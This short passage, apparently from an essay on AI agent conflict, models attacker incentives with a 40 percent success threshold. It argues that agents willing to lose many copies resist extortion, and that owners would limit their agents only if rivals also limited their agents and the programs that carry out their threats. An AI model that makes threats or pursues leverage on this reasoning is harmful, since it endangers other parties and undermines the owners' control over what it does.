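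The agent could still deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed. If an attempt uses 4 units of the attacker's resources and success brings 10, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. An agent willing to lose many copies while blocking intrusions would remain hard to extort and might also keep the chance of success below that threshold.

Owners may hesitate to accept such limits alone, because their agents would lose to agents that never yield. They would therefore want evidence that rivals had also limited their agents and any separate programs that could carry out the agents' threats.
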